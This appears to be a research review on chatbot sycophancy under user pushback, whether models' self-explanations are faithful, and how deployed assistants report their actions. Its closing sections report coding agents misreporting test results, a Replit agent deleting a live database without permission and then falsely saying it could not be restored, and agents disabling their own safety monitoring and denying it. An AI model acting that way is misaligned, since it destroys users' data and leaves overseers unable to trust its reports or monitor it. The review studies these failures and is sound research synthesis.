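When the other answer came with its full reasoning, every model except GPT-4o mini, seven of the eight, accepted it more often as a rebuttal than in the side-by-side comparison. The side-by-side comparison had the widest gap between repairs and losses, about 25 points, so it was the best way to get the right answer out of a disagreement. Adding reasons to a formal rebuttal made models accept it more often, whether or not the reasons led to the right answer.

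The most persuasive message, "The answer should be C", contained no reason. Kim and Khashabi attribute its success to its casual, assertive style. However, the formal rebuttals, unlike the casual ones, included an instruction for the model to take its earlier analysis into account. That instruction may explain some of the difference.

*Who Flips?* (Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues, 2026) tested models without a disagreeing user. The researchers had a model write an argument for a wrong option, then asked the question in a new session. If the model answered correctly, they showed it the argument and remarked neutrally that this reasoning supported another choice. The seven models abandoned between 17.5% (Qwen3.5-35B) and 97.3% (Llama 3.1 8B) of their correct answers, with GPT-5.1 at 23.4%. Unlike in Kim and Khashabi's experiment, longer arguments were not consistently more persuasive. On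 average, models switched 21% of the time on elementary mathematics and 81% on moral disputes.

On average, arguments from other models were about as persuasive as a model's own. But every model switched answers more often if told that it had written the argument itself in an earlier session. The increase averaged 7.1 points and reached 18.7 for one small model. People who question a chatbot's explanation often quote its earlier words back to it, and this result suggests that doing so makes the chatbot more likely to change its answer. The study did not test whether arguments could get models to correct wrong answers, so it can't show whether the models that switched less often were distinguishing good arguments from bad ones or resisting both.

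Suggesting other answers can also make a model less accurate, even when no one objects to its answer. *Stop Listening to Me!* (Guo, Yan and colleagues, 2026) turned multiple-choice medical questions into conversations. The model first chose between the right answer and one wrong answer, and each later turn suggested another wrong answer. On questions from the US medical licensing exam, 14 of 17 models ended up less accurate than when they saw all the options at once, and the average drop was 16.4 points. The design itself causes some of the drop, because each turn is another chance to go wrong and a model that switches cannot switch back.

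The models' poor handling of "none of the above" is more worrying. After correctly rejecting a user's first suggestion, they often accepted a second about as readily when it was wrong as when it was right. Even GPT-5.2, whose accuracy fell by only 2.3 points on one set of clinical cases, became 29.5 points less likely to keep rejecting wrong suggestions.

Later objections change fewer answers than the first. In *Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (2026), simulated users pushed eight models up to three times, and 84% of the answers that models adopted appeared right after the first push. Emotional appeals and fallacious arguments worked slightly less well than repeating the same answer.

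### Why models yield

A common explanation for sycophancy is preference training, in which developers train a model on people's judgments about which of two replies is better. If people tend to favor replies that agree with them, the training rewards agreement. The findings by Sharma and colleagues support the idea that people favor such replies, but they don't show how much of a finished model's sycophancy comes from preference training.

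Yang and colleagues examined three small open models whose developers had released a copy after each stage of training. One test challenged the models' correct answers to math and medical questions. SmolLM3 abandoned 66% of them after its initial training on general text, 53% after training on example conversations, and 48% after preference training. Tülu 3 showed a similar decline. OLMo 3's rate fell from 78% to 61%, then rose to 64%. Across three sycophancy tests, preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average.

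So these models gave in to pushback before preference training began. Preference training may still contribute to this behavior in commercial assistants, which go through much more of it. Example conversations may also come from older assistants that had already learned to please people, which would make preference training an indirect cause.

Yielding can also be sensible, because people presumably object more often to wrong answers than to right ones. Suppose a model is 80% sure of an answer, and users object to 10% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the answer is right after an objection is:

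(0.8 × 0.1) / (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.4) = 50%

In the standard test, the researcher objects to every answer, so an objection is not evidence that the answer is wrong. The model cannot detect this, and a policy that looks gullible in the test might work reasonably well with real users. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) therefore distinguishes yielding to mere insistence from updating on evidence, and warns that indiscriminate training against yielding can impair the model's ability to update.

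This inference can't account for all the results. With the same objection rates, a model that was 90% sure of its answer should still be 69% sure after the objection and keep the answer. But in Lee's experiment, Qwen3-4B abandoned 11.3% of the right answers it had given with at least 90% confidence, even when it had room to reason. The inference also doesn't explain why a model would find an argument more convincing when told that it wrote the argument itself.

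### Do the reasons change too?

Nearly all of these experiments score only the answers, not the explanations. Kim and Khashabi remark that models in their logs seldom apologized and instead "warp or discard their original reasoning to match user rebuttal", but they did not measure how often this happened. Nikeghbal and colleagues measured the wording and length of replies, which describe tone more than reasoning. Compared with replies that kept the right answer, those that gave it up contained about six times as many expressions such as "upon reconsideration" and were shorter (about 1,150 characters versus 1,800).

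In *Talked Out of the Truth*, Islam, Okuyama and colleagues (2026) asked five models questions about images, such as clock faces and medical slides, and then asserted a wrong answer. A panel of language models judged whether each model's answer changed and whether its reasoning shifted toward the user's claim. When the user simply stated the wrong answer in the same message as the question, the reasoning shifted in 31% of cases for the most resistant model and 79% for the least resistant. The researchers then restored the models' original reasoning and had them answer again. On math questions, this recovered 79.2% of the lost correct answers, which is good evidence that the altered reasoning helped produce the wrong ones.

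*Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) found that models' reasons changed much less than their answers. The study collected 71 pairs of responses in which a model accepted a false claim under one prompt and rejected it under another. On a measure of similarity, the reasoning in these pairs scored 0.78, compared with 0.82 for pairs with the same answer and 0.14 for unrelated questions. In one pair, Claude Sonnet 4.6 described Tsutomu Seki as an astronomer, comet discoverer and guitarist both times, but accepted the false claim that he was a politician only once.

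The two results may be compatible. The similarity measure picks up shared facts and could miss a reversal in the last sentence, which a judge looking for concessions would notice. *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (2026) reports that such a reversal is the most common pattern in sycophantic reasoning. The text supports a different answer, or none, and then concludes with the user's. Models also invent reasons for the user's answer. In *Internal Reasoning vs. External Control* (2026), GPT-5.1 correctly calculated that eight apples at $2 each cost $16. The prompt said that the user had got $19, so the model attributed the difference to a charge for shopping bags and answered $19.

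In these studies, the models reasoned toward a new answer and were not asked to explain their first answer again after the challenge. A test of explanations under pushback would need to include that request, because the objection cannot have changed what caused the first answer.

The researcher could ask for an answer and an explanation, then run a branch comparison. Guo and Cui (2026), in *BeliefScope*, provide a useful pattern, although they measure judgments and not explanations. They vary evidence and pressure separately, so that a model gets neither, only one, or both. After each version, the researcher would ask what the answer is now and, in a separate copy of the conversation, why the model gave its first answer. There are four possible outcomes:

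| | Same account of the first answer | New account of the first answer |
|---|---|---|
| Same answer | The objection changed nothing | The model replaced the reason but kept the conclusion, as with the cover letters |
| New answer | The model reconsidered without rewriting its history | The model may have revised its history to fit the new answer |

If a model gives new accounts under pressure alone, but rarely or never in the version with neither, that would show that objections can change what it reports about its past. It would not show which account was true, so the test would work best on questions where the researcher already knows what influenced the first answer.

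### Wording a challenge

The evidence on answers suggests that a user who only suspects a mistake should ask the model to work through the question again instead of expressing doubt. It seems reasonable to apply this cautiously to explanations too. The newspaper moderator could write "Check each phrase of the comment against our rules, then give a label", which doesn't suggest an answer and lets the model reason before giving one. Asking "Are you sure?" and requesting a one-word reply encourages the model to change its label without a reason.

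If the moderator has a competing view, Kim and Khashabi's results suggest opening a new chat and presenting both views side by side, without saying whose they are. A user who knows the right answer can state it, preferably with the evidence. The model will probably adopt it, but its agreement then adds little reason to believe the answer.

When the moderator objects to a model's explanation, they should ask "What led you to flag the comment?" and "Would you flag it now?" as separate questions. If they only say "That can't be why", the model could answer either one.

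## Tests of models: whether self-explanations are faithful

When the moderator asks "What led you to flag the comment?", the reply is useful as an explanation of the label only if it depends on what produced the label. Researchers test this by finding out what influenced a model's answer without asking the model, then comparing that with the model's explanation. In all the experiments below, a language model explains its own answers.

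### A wrong opinion from an expert

*What Would Falsify It?* describes such a test with 2,116 multiple-choice questions, each in two versions. One version opened with a statement that a domain expert had concluded the answer was, for example, C. The expert's option was always wrong. Without the statement, the model chose that option about 22% of the time, and the increase over this baseline measures the expert's influence. In a separate turn, the model then had to continue the text "Why did you choose (C)? Because".

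| Model | Rise in choosing the expert's option (percentage points) | Explanations that credited the expert |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 68.3 | 1.8% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 63.8 | 0.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 65.0 | 6.4% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 29.7 | at most 1.8% |

The sentence about the expert was still in the context, so a model could mention it without any insight into its own workings. Anyone reading the chat could have guessed that it mattered. Even Qwen3-8B's 6.4% overall rate of mentioning the expert overstates how faithful its explanations were, because the rate was only 3.1% when it had followed the expert's opinion, compared with 16.7% when it had resisted it.

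The format may have lowered these figures. Each explanation had to follow the word "Because" and stopped after 48 tokens, and a longer one might have mentioned the expert. The models were also small, and the Qwen models ran with their reasoning mode off. Counting errors don't explain the result, though, because a search through all 8,464 explanations found only eight mentions that the software had missed.

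#### Looking inside the models

A model might leave the expert out of its explanation because it didn't use the expert's opinion when writing the explanation, or because it used the opinion without mentioning it. The text looks the same in both cases, so the researcher also examined the models' internal activity.

One test took the model's activity while it was answering and copied it into the same model while it was explaining. This changed the probabilities for the next word of the explanation by 0.194 on the study's scale. Copying activity from a run in which the expert had named a different option changed them by 0.189, so the change came from the copying itself and had little or nothing to do with what the expert had said.

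In the main test, the researcher looked for a pattern in the internal activity that showed which option the expert had named. Every model had one, with an R² of at least 0.93, where 1 is a perfect fit. The researcher then erased the pattern and measured how far the start of the explanation moved, on a scale where 1 is the effect of actually changing the expert's opinion. The largest effect, in Llama-3.2-3B, was 0.0028. Erasing a pattern fitted to scrambled labels, which carried no information about the expert's choice, produced 61% to 76% of that effect.

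So the models clearly held the information, but the test could not show that their explanations used it. Llama-3.2-1B passed one version of the test, but the edit to its activity was roughly three to twelve times as large as the edits in the control runs, which could explain the difference. The paper concludes that access to the cause is "not established", which is weaker than saying the models have no access. Their explanations could still depend on the expert's opinion through a route these tests did not cover.

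### The argument that models cannot explain themselves

Sarkar (2024), in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, argues that self-explanations are not really explanations, because they do not accurately reflect the mechanical process behind the output. Sarkar calls them "exoplanations" to stress that they come from outside that process, and suggests that chatbots should have guardrails for requests to explain themselves. Herrewijnen and colleagues draw on Sarkar for their point that the same process writes both the answer and the explanation.

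This is a good reason not to take self-explanations on trust, but it doesn't show that they must be wrong. A model uses the same process to name the capital of France as to produce any other text, and it gets the answer right because its training rewarded correct answers to such questions. Ordinary training can't reward true statements about a model's own workings in the same way, because the people who write and rate replies can't see those workings. We should therefore expect unfaithful explanations by default, but a different kind of training could help.

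In *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024) make the more modest recommendation that nobody should assume faithfulness. They reason that too much skepticism about self-explanations probably does little harm, whereas unsupported confidence in them can be very dangerous.

### Objections to the tests

Herrewijnen and colleagues doubt the tests as well as the explanations. Many tests alter the input and check whether the answer changes in the way the explanation implies. But a model can give different answers to the same input, and a trivial edit, such as removing a comma, can also change the answer. Altered text may be so unnatural that the model refuses to respond. A model may also ignore the input and rely on what it learned in training, for instance by still assigning a sentiment to a text after all the emotional words have been removed.

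Researchers can deal with random variation by repeating each run, and with oversensitivity by including a trivial edit as a control. The last problem is partly a finding, because if an explanation attributes the answer to the emotional words and the answer stays the same without them, the explanation is probably wrong, as Herrewijnen and colleagues acknowledge. They also point out that asking for an explanation can change a model's answer, but this isn't a problem if the user asks only after the model has answered.

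Herrewijnen and colleagues propose judging self-explanations by whether they are actionable, meaning that they help people make better decisions. A medical chatbot could set out the clinical evidence for and against each possible diagnosis and leave the decision to the doctor. Researchers would then compare the doctor's decisions with and without this help. This approach works for reasons about the patient, which the doctor can check, but less well for predicting the chatbot's mistakes. Herrewijnen and colleagues concede this, saying that an unfaithful explanation "cannot be safely acted upon" and that explanations should be both faithful and actionable. Their paper is an opinion piece, and they have not tested the evaluation.

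### Predicting a model from its explanations

Simulatability, or how well people can predict a model's answers, is another measure of an explanation's usefulness. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, self-explanations made 28 people only two percentage points more accurate on average at predicting GPT-4's answers to altered questions. The change was six points for questions altered by adding relevant facts, and between minus two and plus one for new questions written by a language model.

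The participants' notes help explain this pattern. People did well when the explanation stated a criterion that also applied to the new question. For example, one explanation mentioned that US schools provide free or cheap lunches to eligible students, and a participant used this to infer what GPT-4 would say about whether students were guaranteed lunch. Other explanations were persuasive but irrelevant. One compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and a participant took this to mean that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous. The researchers cite this as an example of how an explanation can turn a correct guess into a wrong one.

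Explanations improved predictions much more when language models made them than when people did. They raised a weaker model's accuracy by about 31 points and a stronger model's by about 15. Some of this gain may reflect a greater willingness to guess. On one type of question, the weaker model scored only 40.5% without explanations, below the 50% expected by chance, presumably because it could decline to make a prediction. The language model's predictions also matched people's only about 60% of the time, so its gains are a poor guide to what people would learn.

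Explanations that the models gave after answering helped about as much as a chain of thought written beforehand. This is mildly encouraging for users who ask "why?" after getting an answer, but it doesn't show that the explanations were faithful. They could have helped simply by revealing the model's position on school lunches.

### Training models to explain themselves

If self-explanations are unreliable because nothing in training rewards accuracy about the model itself, developers could add such a reward. They first need to know what the accurate explanation would have been. Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025), in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, approximate it by blanking out each word of the input in turn. The influence of a word w on the model's answer ŷ to an input x is:

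I(w) = p(ŷ | x) − p(ŷ | x without w)

Doi and colleagues trained two versions of Tulu-2, an older open model, to name the word in an input that most influenced the model's answer. In "I hate waking up early", for example, that word might be "hate". The researchers also trained versions to blank the word out, or to replace it so that the answer would change. To test an explanation, they edited the input accordingly in a new session and checked whether the model's answer changed.

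Training improved the scores in 15 of 18 combinations of model, task and type of explanation. When the larger model judged the sentiment of tweets, the share of named words that passed the test rose from 14.0% to 25.5%. Its best score, for replacing a word, was 59.5%, and the other 17 scores after training were below 50%. Low scores are partly to be expected, because often no single word decides the answer. On the tweets used for training, blanking out even the most influential word changed the larger model's answer only 30.4% of the time.

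Training a model to name words in one task also helped it somewhat in the other tasks, but training on the other two types of explanation carried over poorly. The gains in faithfulness did not come from greater skill at the tasks, since models that Doi and colleagues trained on the correct answers became better at the tasks but usually gained little or nothing in faithfulness.

#### Rewarding disclosure

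People expect more than a one-word answer when they ask "why?" In *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) trained two models with 8 billion parameters to write explanations in sentences. They inserted either a single word or a hint, such as "My teacher believes the answer is A", into each question. In their example, Jordan stays late at the office to finish a colleague's report, and the model answers that Jordan wants to be helpful. If the word "secretly" is inserted before "stays late", the model might answer that Jordan wants to take the credit. A faithful explanation of the new answer should mention the secrecy.

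They used reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to give the kinds of replies that were rewarded in training. An explanation earned the reward if it mentioned an insertion that had changed the answer, or left out one that had not. A model would gain nothing by mentioning every insertion, because half of the insertions in the data had no effect.

Cheah and colleagues measured the correlation between whether an insertion mattered and whether the explanation mentioned it, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect match. Explanations that mentioned 80% of the insertions that mattered and 20% of those that did not could score 0.6, for example. The models scored near zero before training. After training, Llama 3.1 scored 0.536 for inserted words and 0.664 for hints, and Qwen3 scored 0.404 and 0.607.

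In another experiment, Cheah and colleagues tested whether models could detect an influence separately from whether they disclosed it. They trained the models on examples to answer yes or no when asked whether an insertion had changed their answer. The models became fairly good at this, but their explanations still tended to omit or deny the influences they could detect. A user who suspects a particular influence may therefore learn more by asking about it directly than by asking "why?", at least from a model with this training.

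The paper reports the same two scores for hints, 0.664 and 0.607, in both experiments, which suggests a mistake in one of them. The researchers worked out before training which insertions mattered and did not measure how far the models' answers shifted afterwards, so some of the improvement could come from answers changing to fit the explanations. Learning to disclose one kind of influence hardly helped with the other. The only notable exception was Llama 3.1, which scored 0.178 on hints after training on inserted words.

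#### Explanations that follow changes in behavior

Explanations can go out of date because training changes a model's behavior. Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, found this to be less of a problem than one might expect. They trained Qwen3-8B to predict how its answer would change if a cue, such as a hint about the right option, were removed. The target predictions were based on its behavior before training. Training also penalized changes to its ordinary answers, but some changed anyway.

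The researchers then looked at cases where the old and new behavior called for different predictions. The model's predictions matched the new behavior in 79% of cases involving hints, 82% involving moral judgments and 63% involving refusals of requests. If the model had only memorized facts about its old behavior, its predictions should have matched that behavior instead. Without the penalty, its predictions fitted the old behavior better.

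Guo, Ruis and colleagues also trained a model to give particular answers to nonsense questions, without training it to explain those answers. The model correctly predicted what would happen without the hint 90.5% of the time, whereas a model that had not learned the nonsense questions predicted the first model's behavior no better than chance. So the training seems to have taught the model a general skill of describing its own current behavior.

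Tests of the model's internal activity support the same conclusion. Edits to this activity that changed the model's answers also tended to change its predictions about those answers, with a correlation of 0.89, compared with 0.527 in the model trained without the penalty. By the standards of *What Would Falsify It?*, this evidence is suggestive but not conclusive, because edits at some points might disturb almost anything the model writes.

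This is the best evidence here that a model's statements about itself can depend on what produces its answers. But the model replied in a fixed form to a question that already named the cue, so the moderator would have to ask "Would you have flagged this without the word 'idiots'?" rather than just "Why?" The researchers also trained each model on only one kind of cue. None of the training experiments included a user who disputed the explanation, so it is unclear whether a model trained this way would keep to an accurate explanation when challenged.

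### Refinement without a user

A conversation could improve a model's explanation without new training if questions prompted the model to mention what it had left out. *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (Wang and Atanasova, 2025) tested a version of this called SR-NLE, in which the model also plays the user's role. After giving an answer and an explanation, the model receives feedback on the explanation and rewrites it, up to three times.

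The feedback was either a free-text critique that the model wrote of its own explanation or a list of the five most important words in the input. Wang and Atanasova obtained the list by asking the model to score the words or by calculating the scores from the model's internals.

They tested four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on three sets of questions. As in the experiments by Cheah and colleagues, they inserted a word into the question. If the answer changed and the explanation did not contain the word, they counted the explanation as unfaithful.

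| How the model arrived at its explanation | Unfaithful explanations |
|---|---|
| First attempt | 54.8% |
| Most typical of 20 attempts, without feedback | 49.7% |
| Free-text critique | 47.6% |
| Important words, scored by the model | 37.2% |
| Important words, calculated from the model's internals | 36.0% or 36.3%, depending on the method |

The free-text critique was barely better than picking a typical explanation from 20 attempts. Pointing to particular words worked considerably better, and most of the improvement came in the first round. The result for free-text critique resembles that for FAX, the system that explained game-playing programs, where reconsidering a draft without running any tests made almost no difference.

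The test may overstate that improvement. It penalizes explanations that omit an influential word but not those that mention irrelevant ones, so adding words can only help. Explanations did get longer with each round, but length doesn't fully explain the improvement, because free-text critiques produced the longest explanations and the smallest gains. In a short question, a list of five words may also include the inserted word simply because there are few others to choose from.

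The lists usually came from a reasonable estimate of which words mattered, but a user in a real conversation can only guess. If a model works any five words it receives into its explanation, a user who guesses wrongly will make the explanation worse. A researcher could test whether a model does this by giving it a list of unimportant words and counting how many it adopts. The false suggestion about capital letters in the branch comparison is a similar test.

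The models' own lists were nearly as useful as the calculated ones. Wang and Atanasova take this as a sign that language models can identify what matters to their answers. But an adjective inserted into a sentence may stand out, in which case another model reading the same question could pick it too.

### Checking a self-explanation against evidence

Without such training, a self-explanation is best treated as a hypothesis about the model. If the chatbot gives the word "idiots" as its reason for flagging a comment, the most direct check is still to submit the comment without that word in a new chat.

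The objections from Herrewijnen and colleagues suggest some precautions. The moderator should first submit the original comment several times to see how stable the label is, then try an edit that shouldn't matter, such as removing a comma. If removing the comma changes the label as often as removing "idiots" does, the test provides little evidence about the insult's effect. The moderator should also change something that the explanation did not mention. The models that followed the expert's wrong opinion seldom mentioned it, so a user who tested only the reasons they gave would have missed the main influence.

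Rerunning the model becomes impractical when the input is long or the model has done hours of work. It also shows only which parts of the input mattered, not what happened between the input and the answer. Reading the model's written reasoning can show some of what happened, but perhaps less with newer models. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 2026) reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has also found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

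Lindsey thinks this trend makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitoring that inspects a model's internal activity directly. Some tools turn that activity into words. One of them, the Jacobian lens, estimates how small changes in the activity at each layer would affect later results, and uses these estimates to list concepts that the model represents partway through its computation. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version that gives less weight to noisy estimates and filters out spurious words. In their tests, it more reliably showed the intermediate steps that a model used in its reasoning, though they describe the work as preliminary.

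Such a tool has an advantage over asking the model, because the model doesn't write the description as part of the conversation. But finding a concept in a model's activity doesn't prove that the concept affected the answer or the explanation. In Llama-3.2-3B, the expert's choice could be read almost perfectly from the model's activity, yet erasing it hardly changed the explanation.

The two kinds of check work best together. If the lens showed "expert" while a model was choosing option C, a researcher would have reason to suspect that the opening sentence had influenced the choice, even if the model never mentioned it. Deleting the sentence and asking the question again would then show whether it had. Most users of commercial chatbots can do only the second check, because they cannot see the model's internal activity.

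## Observation of deployed assistants: chat logs and models asked about their own actions

Outside the laboratory, people object to a chatbot's replies in their own words and when they choose, and several collections of real conversations preserve these objections. The assistant that gave the answer also responds to the objection, so any explanation it gives of its answer is a self-explanation. The logs record what people wrote, but not what they thought, what they checked elsewhere, or how the assistant would have responded to a different message.

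### Finding feedback in chat logs

In *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024) looked for feedback that users give without being asked. They used LMSYS-Chat-1M, a million conversations with 25 language models. One of the researchers read the first 300 multi-turn conversations and excluded those that were offensive or not in English. Feedback appeared in 77 of the remaining 223 conversations, with 101 pieces in all.

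| Kind of feedback | Example | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats or rephrases the request | "Actually, I wanted..." | 37 |
| Asks for clarification | "Are you sure?" | 24 |
| Points out a mistake and says how to fix it | "No, I wanted you to..." | 18 |
| Only points out a mistake | "That's incorrect" | 13 |
| Praises or thanks the model | "Thank you" | 9 |

The researchers then had a language model search the whole collection, which yielded about 174,000 examples. In the conversations the researcher had already read, it flagged 134 passages, but only 58 matched the researcher's labels. Some of the mismatches were debatable. One user asked a model how it worked, got a general answer about machine learning, and then asked "Can I make you on my own computer?" The model doing the search labeled this a request for clarification, while the researcher labeled it a new question.

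Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, used the same five kinds of feedback but labelled every user message after the first in 109 conversations. Thirty-four of these were a random sample from WildChat, a collection of chats with OpenAI's models, and in 30 of the 34 the user's second message contained feedback. The count is high partly because the definition is broad. A request such as "Could you label y-axis in this plot?" counts as negative feedback, since it implies that the first plot fell short. Don-Yehiya's team had already found feedback in the other conversations, so those can't be used to estimate how common it is.

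*Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) is a much larger study that used a narrower definition. A language model classified 368,644 user replies to answers that contained a checkable claim or recommendation. In 28.7% of them, the user either checked the answer, for example by asking for a source, or challenged it. The study counted the rest as "accepting", including those from users who looked the matter up elsewhere. A reviewer examined a sample of the replies labeled as checks or challenges and confirmed about nine in ten, but nobody measured how many the model had missed.

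These doubts were concentrated in certain conversations. In the most skeptical tenth of conversations with at least five such replies, at least 70% of the replies contained a check or challenge. People were also about 25 percentage points more likely to challenge an answer if they had just challenged the previous one than if they had accepted it. About 18 points of this difference remained when Biswas and Lin shuffled the order of the replies within each conversation, so it mostly reflects conversations that were contentious throughout rather than one challenge leading to the next.

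The logs are less useful for learning why people object. In one of the two collections, answers with a reasoning trace tended to draw challenges more than checks, while in WildChat the reverse was true. The collections differ in their users, models and export formats, any of which could explain the discrepancy. These studies also don't count objections to an explanation separately from objections to an answer. Biswas and Lin, for example, put "Are you sure?", requests for a source and requests for the grounds of a claim in one category.

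### One message with several purposes

A later paper, *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026), mentions a user who asks for a pasta recipe and afterwards says that it should be vegan. Suppose the message reads "No, a vegan one, and enough for six." The "no" is a complaint, "vegan" may clarify what the user wanted all along, and "enough for six" is a new request. The first recipe was a reasonable answer if the user had never mentioned being vegan, but the log may not show whether they had.

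Researchers usually give a single label to a message that does more than one thing. Biswas and Lin label any message that includes a challenge as a challenge, even if it also asks for evidence. Liu and colleagues found only five messages in their sample that fitted more than one category, including "Good answer could you please continue from 17 step". But their categories cover only feedback, so a complaint combined with a new request would still get one label.

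The same problem affects explanations. The newspaper moderator might write, "It can't be the capitals, half our readers type like that. Look at it again." This rejects the model's reason, adds a fact about the readers and asks for a new decision. If the model then lets the comment through, the log doesn't show which part of the message changed the decision. Finding out would take a branch comparison.

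### Training on feedback

Don-Yehiya and colleagues trained three small models on about 8,400 replies that users had praised. A human judge preferred the trained versions to the originals in 69% to 81.5% of comparisons, depending on the model. However, the originals were base models with no chat training, so almost any decent examples of conversation might have improved them. Praise can also be misleading, since Liu and colleagues found that users often praised models for answering requests the models should have refused.

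Liu and colleagues therefore focused on users' complaints. They had GPT-4o-mini write a new reply to the user's original request, either from scratch or after reading the old reply and the complaint, and trained two small models on the new replies. On a test with short questions, using the complaints improved scores in three of four comparisons and made no difference in the fourth. On a test with longer, harder questions, using them lowered scores in all four comparisons, in one case to 31.8 instead of 51.7.

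Don-Yehiya and colleagues (2026) argue that the usual evaluations fail to show the value of feedback. They took 1,000 real complaints, excluding matters of taste, and had two models revise the replies with and without seeing the complaint. Another model, which saw the complaint, judged whether each revision had addressed it.

| Model revising the reply | Problem fixed without the complaint | Problem fixed with it |
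|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 70% | 89% |
| Qwen3-8B | 26% | 53% |

The judge then compared the revisions side by side, with only the original request for context. When only the revision based on the complaint had fixed the problem, the judge preferred it 34% of the time for Gemini and 54% for Qwen. The judge seems to have missed many improvements that users had asked for.

This could explain some of the earlier disappointing results, but probably not all of them. When Liu and colleagues gave their scoring model the complaint, replies that used the complaint still won only 48% of comparisons with replies written from scratch. The newer study also involved no training, and its automatic verdicts on real complaints agreed only weakly with a human's (0.24, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). The study is good evidence that a complaint helps a model revise the reply in question, but it remains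 uncertain whether training on complaints helps.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues also planted errors in replies and tried less informative feedback. Telling Qwen only that something was wrong raised the share of errors it fixed from 49% to 60%, and telling it how to fix the error raised it to 81%. Every reply in this test contained an error, so unlike in the pushback experiments, the model had no correct answers to abandon.

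All of this training concerned answers rather than explanations. Training on users' reactions to explanations might only make the explanations more plausible, since users can rarely tell whether they are faithful.

### Coding agents' reports on their work

Coding agents are language models that edit files and run commands for a software developer. Their logs contain the commands as well as the conversation, so researchers can sometimes compare what an agent did with what it told the user. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar et al., 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from developers who had agreed to share them. In sessions with Anthropic's Claude Code, users pushed back after about 46% of prompts. They interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns, while the agent stopped to ask for clarification in only about 3% of turns.

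In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) analyzed 20,574 sessions, some from an earlier release of the same collection. They used a language model to find 16,118 episodes in which a developer's objection showed that something had gone wrong. In 22.6% of these, the agent had misreported its own work, for instance by saying that a test or upload had succeeded when it had not.

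The 22.6% figure is a share of complaints, so it does not measure how often agents' reports are false. It leaves out accurate reports and false ones that no developer noticed. Baumann and colleagues cite a separate analysis that found serious overstatements of success in 1.8% of the SWE-chat sessions, but the two figures are not comparable because the второй is a share of sessions.

For about half of the misreports, Tang and colleagues could not determine the cause from the log. An agent might have misread an error message, never run the test, or run it and ignored the result. The full record of commands could distinguish some of these cases, but the researchers had to shorten long agent turns, and the logs often lacked the project files.

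Few episodes were visibly resolved. Of those that were, 91% were resolved after the developer objected, and in 3% the agent corrected itself unprompted. The method exaggerates this contrast because it counted only episodes that involved an objection. Between February 2025 and April 2026, episodes became less frequent overall, but misreporting made up a growing share of them.

### The Replit database

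The best-known case of an agent giving its user a false account involved Replit, a service that builds software from users' instructions. In July 2025, its agent deleted a live database belonging to SaaStr, a company founded by Jason Lemkin. *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025), a report from *The Register* copied in the AI Incident Database, includes Lemkin's claim that he had told the agent not to change any code without permission.

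Lemkin then asked about recovering the data. According to his posts, reproduced by LatestLY, the agent replied that a rollback was impossible in this case and that it had destroyed all versions of the database. He later wrote that the rollback had worked after all. Replit's documentation, as quoted by The Stack, already stated that a rollback reverses database changes. When Lemkin pressed the agent about the deletion, it produced a confession, quoted by Tom's Hardware, that it had "panicked" and run commands without permission.

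| What the agent told Lemkin | Evidence from outside the conversation |
|---|---|
| It had deleted the data | Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed this |
| The data could not be restored | The rollback worked |
| It had "panicked" | None |

The agent was right about the deletion but wrong about the rollback, and Lemkin couldn't have told this from the tone of its messages. The confession was unflattering, but that doesn't make it more trustworthy than the false claim. The agent wrote it with Lemkin's accusations in its context, and the pushback experiments show that some models readily agree with accusations.

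Command logs and backups establish what happened because ordinary software creates them and the user's later questions don't change them. They are less useful for explaining why the agent acted. A command log could show that the agent ran a deletion after an error or an empty result, but not that it panicked. The claim that it panicked is the agent's own explanation, and experiments give little reason to trust such explanations without a separate test.

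A rollback can make later questions harder to answer because it also reverts the agent's conversation context, according to the documentation that The Stack quotes. An agent asked about the deletion afterwards might therefore have no trace of it, so a user who wants to investigate should save the chat and the logs before rolling back.

ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) covers a more recent case, in which an agent weakened a company's internal safety monitoring and then denied it. Such incidents show that deployed agents can give false accounts of their actions, but they become news because they are striking, so we can't use them to estimate how often agents do this.

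### Reviewing a plan before the agent acts

After the deletion, Masad announced several changes to Replit (Fortune, 2025). One was a "planning/chat-only mode", then still in development, in which users could discuss their project with the agent without risking the live code. In such a mode, a user can object to a mistaken step and change the plan before the agent acts, whereas in an ordinary session the user may learn of the mistake only afterwards.

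The user still sees only what the agent writes about its intentions. Approving a plan adds the approval to the context, but does not force the agent to keep to the plan later. Explicit instructions do not guarantee compliance either. Tang and colleagues found that the most common problem, in 38% of episodes, was an agent violating a constraint the developer had stated.

Replit also began separating the databases its agent uses during development from those that serve customers. An agent without access to the live database cannot delete the data there, regardless of what is in the plan or how the agent interprets the user's reply.
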